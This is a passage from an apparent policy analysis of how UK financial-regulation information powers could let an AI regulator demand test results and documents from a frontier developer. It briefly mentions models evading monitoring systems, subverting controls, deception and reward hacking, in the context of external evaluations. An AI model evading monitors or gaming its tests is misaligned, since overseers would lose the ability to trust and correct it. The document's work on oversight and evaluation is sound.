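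But many banks buy AI models through a cloud company, and the Treasury might then designate only the cloud company. The rules require a critical third party to manage the risks in its supply chain, so the regulators could ask the cloud company how it would cope if D withdrew a model. This would put pressure on D through its contract with the cloud company, but D would not have to answer a notice itself.

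Designation would come too late for the present case, because the consultation, representations and regulations would take much longer than three weeks. If the Treasury had designated D a year ago, the regulators could ask how the new model would affect the banks about to switch to it, and D would already have reported any serious failures in its service to those banks. Designation would give the regulators no better reason to ask about biological weapons, because the regime exists to keep financial services running.

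The regime's history is as relevant to AI as its text. In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to name companies. The rules followed eighteen months later, and a year after that the Treasury had still not used the power. Developers released several generations of frontier models over the same period. A statute that depends on ministers naming each company needs either a deadline for the first list or a rule that covers companies automatically until ministers decide.

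### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The government's own proposal comes from another branch of law. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on operators of essential services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, and on some digital companies, including cloud providers. As introduced, the bill covered operators whether or not they were established in the UK.

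In the Lords' July 2026 debate on the bill's general principles (its second reading), a minister listed some of the organisations the bill would bring under the regulations. Westminster Brief reports that they include large data centres, companies that control significant flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large providers of outsourced IT support. Regulators would also be able to designate "critical suppliers" to the organisations the regulations cover.

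The bill did not originally mention AI as a separate risk, and the government opposed adding it. When MPs proposed amendments on AI during the Commons committee stage in February 2026, the minister called the bill "technology-agnostic" and said that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk (transcript in TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*).

By the autumn the government had changed its mind. In his 12 October statement, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and with loss of control, where an AI system acts beyond its instructions. He mentioned near-miss reporting and better ways of understanding AI incidents so that others could learn from them. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October.

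#### What the clause would allow

Smith, who opposes the clause, describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the official purpose is to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. It adds that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

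The two accounts are compatible if the clause mainly gives ministers a power to make regulations. Such a clause can allow extensive regulation without imposing any duties when it becomes law. Regulations that ministers have yet to write would then determine what a developer must hand over, how quickly, and who may inspect it.

Inspection and testing would go well beyond section 165. Powers on the scale Smith describes would come close to the "model access" that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants.

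Yet the committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among its ten gaps in a report it agreed on 10 November, three weeks after the government tabled the clause. Perhaps its members did not want to count a power that was not yet law. They may also have thought a power aimed at cyber security would not be enough.

#### Which developers it would reach

On Smith's reading, the bill covers developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based. The open-weight case is more contentious because the bill as introduced defined a critical supplier as someone who supplies goods or services directly to a covered organisation. A developer may never have dealt with an energy company that downloaded its model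 for free.

D's position under the 2018 regulations is almost the reverse of its position under FSMA. The regulations do not cover banks, because financial regulators already impose their own security requirements, so D's sales to banks and an insurer would not make it a critical supplier. A single contract with an electricity network might, and so might an agreement to offer its models through a cloud company, since the regulations cover cloud providers.

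If D had that electricity contract and ministers had already made the regulations, a regulator could plausibly demand D's hacking tests, its records of security incidents and a description of the safeguards against misuse. It might also be able to test the new model itself. It would again struggle to justify asking for the biological-weapon results, because a power to protect electricity networks from cyberattack does not obviously extend to pathogens, though Narayan's reference to loss of control suggests that ministers have more than hacking in mind.

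The 2018 regulations also contain a precedent for the preliminary power that a capability threshold would need. They let regulators ask any person for the information needed to decide whether that person should be covered as an operator of an essential service.

#### The objection about scrutiny

Smith's main complaint is that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause. The government tabled it at the last stage when peers could make substantial amendments, and she expected the debate on 26 October, a week later, to be either House's only real chance to examine it.

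The dates support her. UK Parliament's record of the bill shows that the Commons finished with it on 16 June. The Lords Constitution Committee reported on it on 1 July, and the Delegated Powers Committee, which examines the powers that bills give to ministers, reported on 21 July. Peers began examining it in detail in committee on 1 September. All of this took place before the AI clause existed. MPs can debate Lords amendments when a bill returns to them, but usually only briefly.

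Narayan, for the government, promised on 12 October to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The consultation on the regulations should also give developers a chance to argue over the details, which they might not have had if the government had rushed them into the bill.

That defence is reasonable for the detail but less convincing for the limits of the power, meaning whom ministers may regulate and what they may make a company do. Parliament sets those limits in the clause itself. MPs and peers can approve or reject the later regulations but cannot normally amend them, so a consultation does not replace the scrutiny the clause did not receive.

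Like Reynolds, Smith worries about losing access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Delay is a real problem, but on these figures it seems a modest one, since developers released the great majority of models on time even in the EU, which has far more AI law than Britain. The comparison cannot show how developers would respond to compulsory inspection, which is a heavier demand than paperwork.

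### Choosing a pattern

The routes differ most in what makes a company answerable and in what has to happen before a regulator can send the first notice.

| Route | What makes a supplier such as D answerable | Before the first notice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 165A | It serves an authorised person, and the PRA sees a serious threat | A warning and time to object, unless urgent | UK financial stability |
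| Application by reference | New law puts it on the list | An Act, and usually regulations | Whatever the new law provides |
| Critical third parties | The Treasury designates it | Consultation, representations and regulations | Reliable services to the financial sector |
| Cyber bill clause | It supplies an essential service, on Smith's reading | Regulations, after consultation | Cyber security of essential services |

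Section 165A, the critical third party regime and, as Smith reads it, the cyber clause all cover a supplier because others depend on it. That suits a cloud company, whose main danger to the public is an outage. But a frontier model can be dangerous even when it works perfectly, and the people it harms may have no contract with the developer. A small laboratory with a powerful model and no customers would fall outside all three, however alarming its test results.

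Application by reference avoids this problem because the borrowed power has no fixed purpose, so Parliament would have to supply one. It would have to state plainly that the regulator's job includes assessing what frontier models can do. That short provision would settle more arguments about D than any change to the list of who can receive a notice.

Parliament could combine that purpose with the warning and the duty to give reasons from section 165B, and the duty to report incidents from the critical third party rules. If Parliament also made developers tell the regulator when they began training a frontier model, the regulator could send D its warning months before the release, and D could object while still running the tests.

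## What a notice can demand

Under a power modelled on section 165, an AI regulator could require Developer D to provide only information or documents. That would cover most of what the regulator wants from D, but not a test that D never ran. When financial regulators need an analysis that nobody has done, they can require a report from an independent expert, usually at the firm's expense. An AI regulator would need a similar power.

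### Information and documents

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the recipient of a notice "provides" information and "produces" documents. A document already exists, and the recipient hands it over as it stands. Information need not already be written down. If the FCA asks a lender for the minutes of its March board meeting, the lender sends the minutes, however little detail they contain. If the FCA asks who decided to raise the interest rate on a loan, and why, the lender has to write an answer even if no minutes record the decision.

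*Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 417* (2000) defines "document" to include information recorded in any form, which covers emails, voice recordings and databases. If a record cannot be read directly, the recipient has to produce a legible copy or, since 2003, a file from which one can readily be produced. If D kept its incident log in software it wrote for itself, it would have to export the log into a format the regulator could open.

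The regulator can name a particular item ("specified") or describe a type of item ("of a specified description"). For example, a notice might ask a developer for its 14 November report on a new model's hacking tests, or for every report since January on the model's ability to break into computer networks. The regulator can name the November report only if it knows the report exists. If it describes a type of report instead, the developer has to search its own files and decide which reports fit.

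An AI regulator would rely on descriptions far more than the PRA does. The PRA's staff deal with the same banks every year and learn which committees meet and what papers they receive. A new regulator would not know what D calls its internal reports. If it described them loosely, D could read the words narrowly and leave out something embarrassing, and if it described them very broadly, D could overwhelm the regulator with files. The "reasonably required" test limits how broad the description may be.

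### Form and verification

Subsection 5 lets the FCA set the form of the answers. For example, it could send ten lenders the same spreadsheet and tell each to fill in its loan sales by month, so that it could compare the lenders.

An AI regulator could require developers to report their safety tests on a common template. Each developer might have to state how many hacking tasks the model attempted and completed, what tools it had and whether the safeguards were switched on. Developers design many of their own tests, so the scores would still not be comparable, but the template would show where the tests differed, which a developer's own summary may not make clear.

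The subsection applies to information that the recipient provides, so the regulator cannot use it to make D rewrite an existing report. D produces the report as it is. If the report is confusing, the regulator can ask separate questions about it.

Subsection 6 lets the regulator require a firm to verify information, which means showing that it is right, and to authenticate documents, which means showing that they are genuine. The regulator can choose any reasonable method. A director might have to sign a statement that the figures are correct, or the firm might have to supply the records behind them. For a document, the firm might have to confirm that the copy is complete and is the final version.

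D's head of safety could have to sign the account of the new model's safeguards. People tend to check a document more carefully before they sign it, and the signature would make it harder for D to blame a junior employee for an error. But verification only improves the answer to the question the regulator asked. D could truthfully verify that its model failed every hacking test it took, although the tests were easy.

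### Explaining and tracing documents

Technical documents often mean little to an outsider. *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 175* (2000) therefore adds several powers that apply once a regulator can require a document:

- The regulator can copy the document or take extracts, and can keep the original for as long as it considers necessary.
- It can require an explanation from the person who produced the document, or from that person's current or former directors, controllers, auditors, employees, and any actuary, accountant or lawyer whom the person instructed.
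- If the recipient fails to produce the document, the regulator can require a statement of where it is, to the best of the recipient's knowledge and belief.
- If the document appears to be in somebody else's possession, the regulator can demand it from that person.

The power to require an explanation would be especially useful with AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and a copy of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. It still asked the company more than two dozen questions about particular parts of the report. A regulator with less expertise than METR would probably have more questions.

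Section 175 also widens the group of people who must answer. Section 165 does not reach the ordinary employees of a firm's parent company. But if the parent itself has to produce a test report, the regulator can require any of the parent's current or former employees to explain it, including the engineer who ran the test. This power covers only the document, so only appointed investigators could question the engineer about her work in general.

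If D replied that it had deleted its incident log, the regulator could require D to state where any copy was, and send a separate demand for information about who deleted the log and when.

#### Documents that someone else holds

Developers store files with cloud companies and hire outside organisations to test their models. If D kept only a summary of an outside test and the evaluator had the full report, the regulator could require the evaluator to produce it. An AI statute with an equivalent of section 175 would therefore not need to list evaluators among the people who can receive notices. An evaluator withholding the report until D paid its bill would still have to produce it, but would keep its claim on the document.

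The same provision narrows the gap that section 165 leaves for banks' suppliers. Suppose a bank's staff use D's model, and D holds the only record of their conversations with it. Because the PRA could require the bank to produce that record, it could demand it from D instead.

Read literally, the provision might go much further, because it does not expressly require the bank to have any right to the document. The PRA could then try to obtain D's unpublished test results through any bank that the results would help it supervise. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would make the careful list in subsection 7 almost pointless.

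### Making something new

A recipient sometimes has to create a document to comply. If the regulator asks D how many times users got past its safeguards this year, D must count the entries in its log and write down the total. If the regulator wants the incidents in a table sorted by type and severity, subsection 5 supports that too. D already has the facts and only has to arrange them.

Reasons are also information. D can explain why it decided that a test score was low enough to release the model, because the people who made the decision know their reasons. D can also answer questions about what it believes, such as whether its staff think the model could help a novice make a pathogen, because they know what they think.

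It is less clear what a notice can demand if nobody at D has considered the question. D's scientists would have to do an analysis to reach a view, and running an experiment would mean producing a new fact. The Act does not define the boundary between collecting information and creating it. The ordinary meaning of "provide" suggests that the recipient must have the information or be able to find it. Parliament also created a separate power to require expert reports, and that power would be much less useful if section 165 already covered them.

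That argument is not conclusive, because the separate power would still be useful for getting a report from an independent expert, which is more valuable than one from the firm. But the FCA makes a similar distinction. *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, the part of its Handbook on expert reports, treats section 165 and the FCA's investigation powers as more suitable for historic information and evidence. The FCA may use section 166 when it wants expert analysis or recommendations.

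In practice a firm may do a modest analysis without arguing about whether it has to, because the FCA considers how cooperative the firm has been when deciding whether to require an expert report. That report would probably cost the firm more than the analysis.

### Skilled person reports

*Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 166* (2000) covers expert reports on any matter on which a regulator could require information or documents from the firm under section 165. The expert can produce findings that did not exist before, so these reports are well suited to cases where a firm has never examined a problem. The FCA also uses them to check information that a firm has already given it.

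The regulator can require the firm to commission the report or can appoint the expert itself. If the firm commissions it, the regulator must nominate or approve the expert. The FCA and the PRA both have panels of approved suppliers for work they commission directly. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, a firm that hires its own expert may propose someone outside the panel. The PRA directs firms to its panel and asks them for a shortlist.

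Conflicts of interest are a danger when a firm hires its own examiner, so both regulators consider whether the expert would be judging its own earlier work and whether it is detached enough from the firm. In its contract with the expert, the firm must also waive any duty of confidentiality that would get in the way of reporting to the FCA, and must require the expert to tell the FCA about certain serious matters, such as a significant breach of the rules. The FCA can enforce these terms itself, and the firm cannot change them without the FCA's consent.

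The firm normally pays the expert, whether the firm or the regulator does the hiring. It must also give the expert reasonable help, including access to its records, and can usually comment on a draft of the report. An expert hired by the firm normally reports through the firm, and one hired by the regulator reports directly to the regulator.

Under section 166A, if a firm has broken a rule requiring it to collect certain information and keep it up to date, the regulator can have a skilled person collect it. An equivalent power would work well against an AI developer that failed to keep an incident log, provided the law had required it to keep one.

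#### How many, and at what cost

The regulators commission few of these reports. The FCA commissioned 31 in the year to March 2026 and appointed the expert itself in five of them. Twelve of its reports were on financial crime. The PRA commissioned 14 in the year to February 2026, half as many as the year before, and firms hired the expert in every case. Only three of the 45 reports fell under technology and information management.

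The 19 reviews the FCA completed in the year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) reports that the three insurance reviews it completed cost only about £625,000 in total. The PRA's 14 cost an estimated £7 million, an average of £500,000, although most were unfinished when it published the figure.

The regulators still commission few reports. The FCA commissioned eight between April and June 2026, and the PRA's *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27* lists four between March and May.

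A bill for £2.5 million would be minor for a company that can afford to train frontier models, but it could be a serious burden for a laboratory with a few dozen staff. An AI regulator would therefore need to take account of cost, as the financial regulators do.

The shortage of experts would be a bigger problem. The FCA's 31 reports came from 11 different firms, and accountants, lawyers and consultants can do much of the work. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and several already work with the developers. The regulator could appoint AISI, which has the skills and does not depend on developers for its income, but that would risk AISI's early access to models, which officials already fear losing.

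### Sorting D's material

If an AI statute copied sections 165, 166 and 175 with suitable purposes, most of the material from D would be straightforward:

| What the regulator wants | Category | What D would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests that D has run | Documents | Hand over the reports and the recorded scores |
| The incident log | Document | Produce a readable copy |
| Incidents by type and month | Information | Compile the figures in the form requested |
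| A description of the safeguards | Information | Write it, and verify it if asked |
| The reason for a pass mark in a test | Information, or an explanation of a document | Explain it |
| A report that only an outside evaluator has | Document held by a third person | Nothing, if the regulator goes to the evaluator |
| The result of a test that D has never run | Neither | Pay for an expert report, or submit to testing |

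Two other requests would fit the wording less well. Model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model behaves, are recorded information and so arguably a document, but a legible copy would be useless to a reader and dangerous if it leaked. Live access to a model is the use of a service, which is hard to describe as either providing information or producing a document.

The most important case is a risk that D has not tested. Suppose D measured whether the new model could break into a network, but not whether it could do so while evading a monitoring system. The regulator could ask D to confirm that it had not run the test, and D's answer would count as information. To get the result, the regulator would need an expert or a testing power.

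Section 166 as it stands may not let the expert run the test. The firm must give "all such assistance" as the expert may reasonably require, which is wide enough to include time on the model, but the examples in the FCA's Handbook are records, explanations and access to the firm's auditor. An AI statute should state that the expert may test the model, and on what equipment, because D could otherwise spend the three weeks disputing it.

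Even with clear wording, three weeks would be very short. The FCA normally discusses the scope, cost and choice of expert with the firm before it decides to require a report, and if the firm hires the expert, it then has to agree a contract. The FCA lists urgency as a reason for appointing the expert itself. An AI regulator could save more time by choosing its experts and agreeing the terms of access with each developer well before any release.

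### What the developer chose to measure

A developer's documents would mainly show what it had decided to look for. This is the main weakness of disclosure through documents, and section 165 could make it worse. If the regulator can demand every test result, a developer has a reason to avoid tests that might go badly, or to discuss the results without writing them down.

An information notice can reduce the problem. The regulator could ask which tests D had considered and rejected, and who rejected them. It could send every developer the same list of risks and ask what each had done about them, so that a gap at D would stand out. A power to require expert reports would also weaken the incentive to avoid testing, since D might have to pay for the test anyway and would lose control over how it was run. None of this would help much with a danger that neither D nor the regulator had thought of.

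*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that examining only the finished model shortly before its public release is not enough. Some of the worst risks could arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An incident log and a description of the monitoring system would help with both, because D's documents would give a regulator information that it could not get by testing the final model.

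#### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research prefers to put outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Two developers began doing versions of this in autumn 2026, though no British law required it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its reports.

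A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group may publicly explain what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

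Transluce's project is the most relevant to the weakness of paper disclosure. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). The reviewers are examining OpenAI's choice of what to measure as well as its results. A skilled person could do the same at D, but Transluce has allowed six weeks for one group of tests, and D's release is three weeks away.

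The companies still set the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that the limited access falls short of the 12 September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Outsiders may not see the evidence even when a developer gives an assessor generous access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

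Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is fair when applied to the public, but much weaker when applied to a regulator that can protect it. A British official reading METR's report today sees only what everybody else sees. An equivalent of section 165 would let the official demand the passages Anthropic removed, and an equivalent of section 175 would let the official ask for an explanation of them.

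A statute could also build on the voluntary arrangements by borrowing the FCA's contract rules. With the regulator's approval, D could keep its existing evaluators, but their contracts would have to let them answer the regulator's questions and require them to report serious dangers. D could not remove that duty by changing the contract.

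## The "reasonably required" test

A regulator that could demand the passages Anthropic removed from METR's report could also try to demand everything else in the company's files. Under FSMA, the main limit on such demands is section 165(4), which lets the regulators ask only for material "reasonably required" in connection with their statutory functions. Parliament could easily copy those words into an AI statute, but they would do very little to limit the AI regulator's demands unless Parliament also defined its functions.

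### The words of the subsection

The most important word in the test is "functions". A function is a job or power that a statute gives to a public body. The FCA's functions include deciding licence applications, supervising firms, making rules and penalising firms that break them. Section 165(4) covers functions conferred "by or under" FSMA, meaning those given by the Act itself or by regulations made under it. The *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012) inserted a provision into FSMA that treats the FCA's functions under the Insolvency Act 1986, the Banking Act 2009 and the 2012 Act as if FSMA had conferred them, so section 165(4) covers those too.

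The 2012 Act also gave the FCA objectives, such as protecting consumers. The FCA must pursue them when doing its jobs, but they do not give it new jobs. It therefore could not demand D's biological-weapon tests merely because consumers would be safer if somebody checked them.

"In connection with" requires only a loose link to the regulator's functions. The FCA could ask one lender about a broker it suspects of fraud, or ask 20 insurers for sales figures while deciding whether to write a new rule, even if it suspected none of them. The subsection also refers to the functions of "either regulator", so on a literal reading the FCA could collect material that the PRA needs.

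To be "reasonably required", information must be more than interesting to the regulator, but it need not be indispensable. The word "reasonably" also makes the test objective, so the regulator's sincere belief that it needs a document is not enough if that belief is unreasonable.

#### The Bank of England's needs

Subsection 4 gives the PRA a second ground for sending a notice, which lets it ask for material that the Bank of England reasonably requires for its functions in pursuit of its financial stability objective. If the Bank wanted to know how lenders would cope with a collapse in office prices, the PRA could ask them, even if it had no concern about any particular lender. The FCA cannot use this ground.

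An AI regulator could collect material for AISI in the same way, but the arrangement works in finance because the Bank of England Act 1998 sets out the Bank's objective. A recipient can compare the request with that objective.

### The investigators' tests

Investigators appointed under FSMA work under different limits, which the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* set out as follows when Parliament passed it:

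| Section | When it applies | Limit on what the investigator can demand |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | General investigations of a firm | The investigator must reasonably consider the material relevant to the investigation |
| 172 | Particular suspected breaches, when questioning people with no connection to the suspect | The investigator must be satisfied that the demand is "necessary or expedient" |
| 173 | Suspected insider dealing and similar offences | The investigator must consider that the person may have relevant information |

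All three depend on the investigator's opinion, although section 171 requires that opinion to be reasonable. Section 165(4) does not mention the regulator's opinion, so on paper the mildest power in Part XI has the most objective limit. That seems sensible, because a regulator can use section 165 against a firm it does not suspect of anything.

A demand from investigators can also be measured against the subject of their investigation, and the person investigated normally receives a written notice giving the reason for the investigation. A section 165 demand can be measured only against the regulator's functions, which are much broader. The few court rulings on FSMA's information powers do not supply a narrower standard for section 165, and the Court of Appeal's *Financial Services Authority (FSA) & Ors v Amro International SA* concerned an investigators' notice.

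### Proportionality

Section 3B of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lists eight principles for both regulators. One is that a burden on a firm should be proportionate to the benefits the regulator expects from it, "considered in general terms". The regulator does not have to put a monetary value on the burden or the benefits.

This principle limits notices only indirectly. The regulators must have regard to the principles when carrying out their "general functions", which are broadly making rules, issuing codes and guidance, and settling policy. Sending a notice to a particular bank is not one of these functions, so the principle should influence the FCA's policy on when to send notices. A bank that objected to a particular notice would do better to argue that the material was not reasonably required.

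The principle may soon matter less. A minister explained that clause 17 of a new bill would require the regulators to consider the eight principles when they write long-term strategies, instead of each time they act (Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*). Baroness Noakes called this "a shockingly bad decision" (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*). She argued that proportionality matters most when regulators design particular burdens, and that strategies are too abstract for it to have much effect. Peers were still tabling amendments in mid-August (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments on Report*, 2026).

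Her argument is stronger for AI than for finance. Banks have departments that answer regulators, whereas a laboratory with a few dozen staff might have to take researchers off safety work to answer a long notice. An AI statute should require each notice to be proportionate, in the same subsection as the "reasonably required" test.

### How judges read the words in tax cases

Judges have rarely had to interpret section 165(4), but they often interpret the same phrase, "reasonably required", in tax law. Under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008, an officer of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, can demand information or documents reasonably required to check a person's tax position.

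#### Connection

The High Court's *Kotton v First Tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) & Anor* (2019) arose from a Swedish investigation. Alexander Kotton had officially moved from Sweden to Switzerland in 2004. The Swedish tax authority believed he still lived in Sweden between 2012 and 2015, and asked HMRC to get his card records from American Express in London. The records might show where he had been buying meals and flights. HMRC's officer asked the Swedish authority for a better explanation before obtaining a tribunal's approval for the notice.

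Kotton argued that the Swedish enquiry was unreasonable and that the Swedes could not need the records, since they claimed to have proof already. Mrs Justice Simler rejected both points and upheld the notice. She required a genuine investigation, neither irrational nor in bad faith, and "a rational connection" between the investigation and the documents. HMRC did not have to show that the investigation was necessary or that any tax would turn out to be due. The existing evidence did not make the records unnecessary, because the records might support or undermine it.

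Under that approach, an AI regulator could ask for D's test results without first suspecting that the new model was dangerous. D could not refuse on the ground that AISI had already tested the model, since D's own results might contradict AISI's.

#### Breadth

A connection is not always enough. In *Apsley Way Property Holdings Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal also considered whether each demand was objectively reasonable. A demand could fail if it was a "fishing expedition", disproportionate or excessively onerous.

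Apsley Way, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, had bought a London building from a sister company for £5.85 million and let it back to the seller. HMRC suspected that the companies' common owners had set the loan and the rent to suit themselves, and that somebody in Britain might really be running Apsley Way. HMRC's two notices asked who had agreed the loan, who had appointed the directors and who ultimately owned the group.

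The company replied that it paid 20% tax as a foreign landlord and would pay only 19% as a British company, so HMRC had nothing to gain. The tribunal held that this was irrelevant, because an exercise that shows the taxpayer has paid too much still counts as a check. It removed two items that the company had already supplied and upheld almost everything else. It was concerned about a demand for all correspondence that mentioned any trust, but upheld it because it covered only the two tax years under enquiry.

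HMRC did worse against Parker Hannifin, an engineering group, over tax relief on the interest on a £238 million bond. RPC's *Tribunal varies Schedule 36 information notice* describes how HMRC gave the company a list of search terms and demanded every email that matched. The search produced more than 11,000 results. The company's advisers handed over the 1,695 they judged relevant, but HMRC wanted the rest.

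The tribunal accepted that HMRC could use search terms to describe documents. But it held that most of the emails were not reasonably required, since they included correspondence with the auditor and messages about unrelated transactions. It narrowed the notice, and said it would have set the whole notice aside as far too broad if the company had appealed before searching.

AI developers discuss much of their work in written messages, so a regulator would be tempted to make the same demand. A search for "jailbreak", the usual word for getting past a model's safeguards, would find serious incidents at D along with many jokes and links to news stories. The search would be a reasonable way to find documents, but a poor test of which ones D had to hand over. HMRC accepted that Parker Hannifin's advisers had sifted the emails honestly and competently. An AI regulator might not trust D's lawyers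 as readily, and could use an equivalent of subsection 6 to make someone senior verify how they had sifted the documents.

#### When the need ends

The First-tier Tribunal's *Mumtaz Hussain v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) concerned the owner of a travel and money-transfer business in Luton. He had put down £100,000 in cash on a house in a year when he declared an income of £8,766. He said the money came from family property in Pakistan and that several people had carried it into Britain for him. HMRC asked for about 25 categories of documents, which an internal review reduced to six.

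HMRC then issued a tax bill for 2004–05, the year he bought the house. An officer must believe that somebody has underpaid to issue a bill, but needed only a reason to suspect it to issue the notice. HMRC would not tell the tribunal what it had learned between the notice and the bill. The tribunal therefore found that HMRC had not proved that it still needed mortgage papers for that year, and excluded them. It upheld the demands for later years.

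Kotton lost a similar argument, but the Swedish authorities were still trying to establish where he had lived, whereas HMRC had apparently already reached its conclusion on Hussain's 2004–05 income. Similarly, an AI regulator that had already decided to warn the public about D's model might need a new reason to request more evidence of the same danger.

#### Background information

The tribunal in *Lifeplus Europe Ltd v HMRC* (2026) took a stricter line. Tax Journal quotes it as holding that documents that are merely "informative" or give useful context are not reasonably required. HMRC must connect them with an identified tax issue.

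That would be awkward for a supervisor. The PRA reads a bank's committee papers partly to learn how the bank thinks, so that it can spot problems no one has identified yet. A new AI regulator would need such background information even more. To make sure the regulator could get it, Parliament would have to make understanding developers' safety practices one of the regulator's statutory functions, because a court might otherwise follow the stricter tax decisions.

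### "Everything forever"

The liquidators of Eversholt Rail (365) Ltd knew almost nothing about the company, which had no employees and practically no documents because a sister company had run its business under a service agreement. They asked the court to order the sister company and its solicitors to hand over copies of every document relating to the company's business, dealings, affairs or property. The request had no limit of time or subject, and the court called it an "everything forever" request.

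The Insolvency Act lets liquidators ask a company's former staff and managers for what they "reasonably require", and the courts apply the same limit when a liquidator seeks an order against outsiders. A judge refused a request from liquidators in 2024, and Sir Anthony Mann dismissed the appeal in 2026, South Square's *New Judgment* reports. According to Restructuring GlobalView, the court accepted that rebuilding a company's knowledge was a legitimate aim, but the liquidators' ignorance did not excuse them from justifying the scope of their request.

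They also warned that groups would copy the arrangement to keep documents away from liquidators. The court was not persuaded, but it did not rule out that a properly justified request for everything might succeed in another case.

Of these cases, Eversholt is closest to the position of a new AI regulator. The regulator would know very little about D, and D would have nearly all the documents. The regulator would have one advantage over the liquidators, since it could ask D what documents existed and then choose among them.

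### How far the cases carry over

None of these rulings settles what section 165(4) means. Tax and insolvency statutes have different purposes, and First-tier Tribunal decisions are not binding, even on the same tribunal.

The procedure under section 165 also differs, because the recipient of a notice cannot appeal to a tribunal and the regulator needs nobody's approval to issue one. A taxpayer who receives a notice from HMRC can usually appeal to the tribunal, which can remove individual items from the notice, and HMRC accepted in Hussain's case that it had to prove it needed the information. To get Kotton's records from American Express, HMRC needed either his agreement or the tribunal's approval, although a 2021 change in the law now lets it demand customers' information from financial institutions without either. Liquidators need a court order to compel outsiders to disclose information.

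The same words are therefore a weaker protection in section 165. HMRC drafts a notice to a taxpayer knowing that a judge may check it line by line, whereas the FCA mostly applies the test to its own notices. *Kotton* is probably the best guide because the judge was reviewing whether HMRC had acted lawfully, not deciding afresh what it needed.

Copying the words "reasonably required" from FSMA would therefore not be enough to produce results like Parker Hannifin's, which came from the right of appeal as much as from the wording.

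### Nothing to measure against

The argument that section 165(4) would fail if Parliament copied it on its own has three premises:

1. The subsection allows a request only if the regulator reasonably requires the material in connection with functions that a statute has given it.
2. No statute gives AISI any functions.
3. A request cannot be connected with functions that do not exist.

If AISI received the power in its present form, no request could pass a literal reading of the test, because the test depends on functions under the Act that AISI does not have. D's lawyers could refuse the first notice on that ground.

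AISI's lawyers might answer that sending notices would itself be a statutory function. But any information a notice requested would then be reasonably required in connection with that function. The limit would have no effect, so a court would be unlikely to accept this reading.

AISI tests models every week because ministers set it up to do so, but that work would not meet the test. The subsection refers to functions conferred "by or under this Act", and a minister's decision to set up a team does not confer functions in that way. Parliament could delete those words, but the test would then depend on whatever ministers currently wanted AISI to do, and they could widen the power by changing its instructions.

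The tax cases point to a better objection. Schedule 36 ties the test to a purpose, checking somebody's tax position, without mentioning functions, and the tribunals apply it without difficulty. Parliament could likewise let an AI body demand what it reasonably required "for the purpose of assessing the risks of a frontier model", without giving it a long list of duties.

So the argument shows less than it first seems to. Parliament can use the test without creating a body as elaborate as the FCA, but it must enact some purpose first. Functions are still the better choice if the regulator is to act on what it learns. It is much easier to say whether a document would help the regulator decide if D can release a model than whether it would help the regulator assess risk in general.

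### How broad a function should be

Parliament could give the regulator a function such as "monitoring risks from advanced AI". Ministers would like the phrase because it would not go out of date, but it would exclude very little. It can be compared with a narrower function, "assessing the dangers of a new model before its release":

| Request to D | Connected with monitoring AI risks? | Connected with assessing the new model? |
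|---|---|---|
| Results of the new model's hacking tests | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for next year's training runs | Yes | Probably not |
| Board minutes that mention safety | Yes | Only those that bear on the new model |
| Resignations from the safety team | Yes | Perhaps, if the team was testing the model |
| Complaints about the office canteen | No | No |

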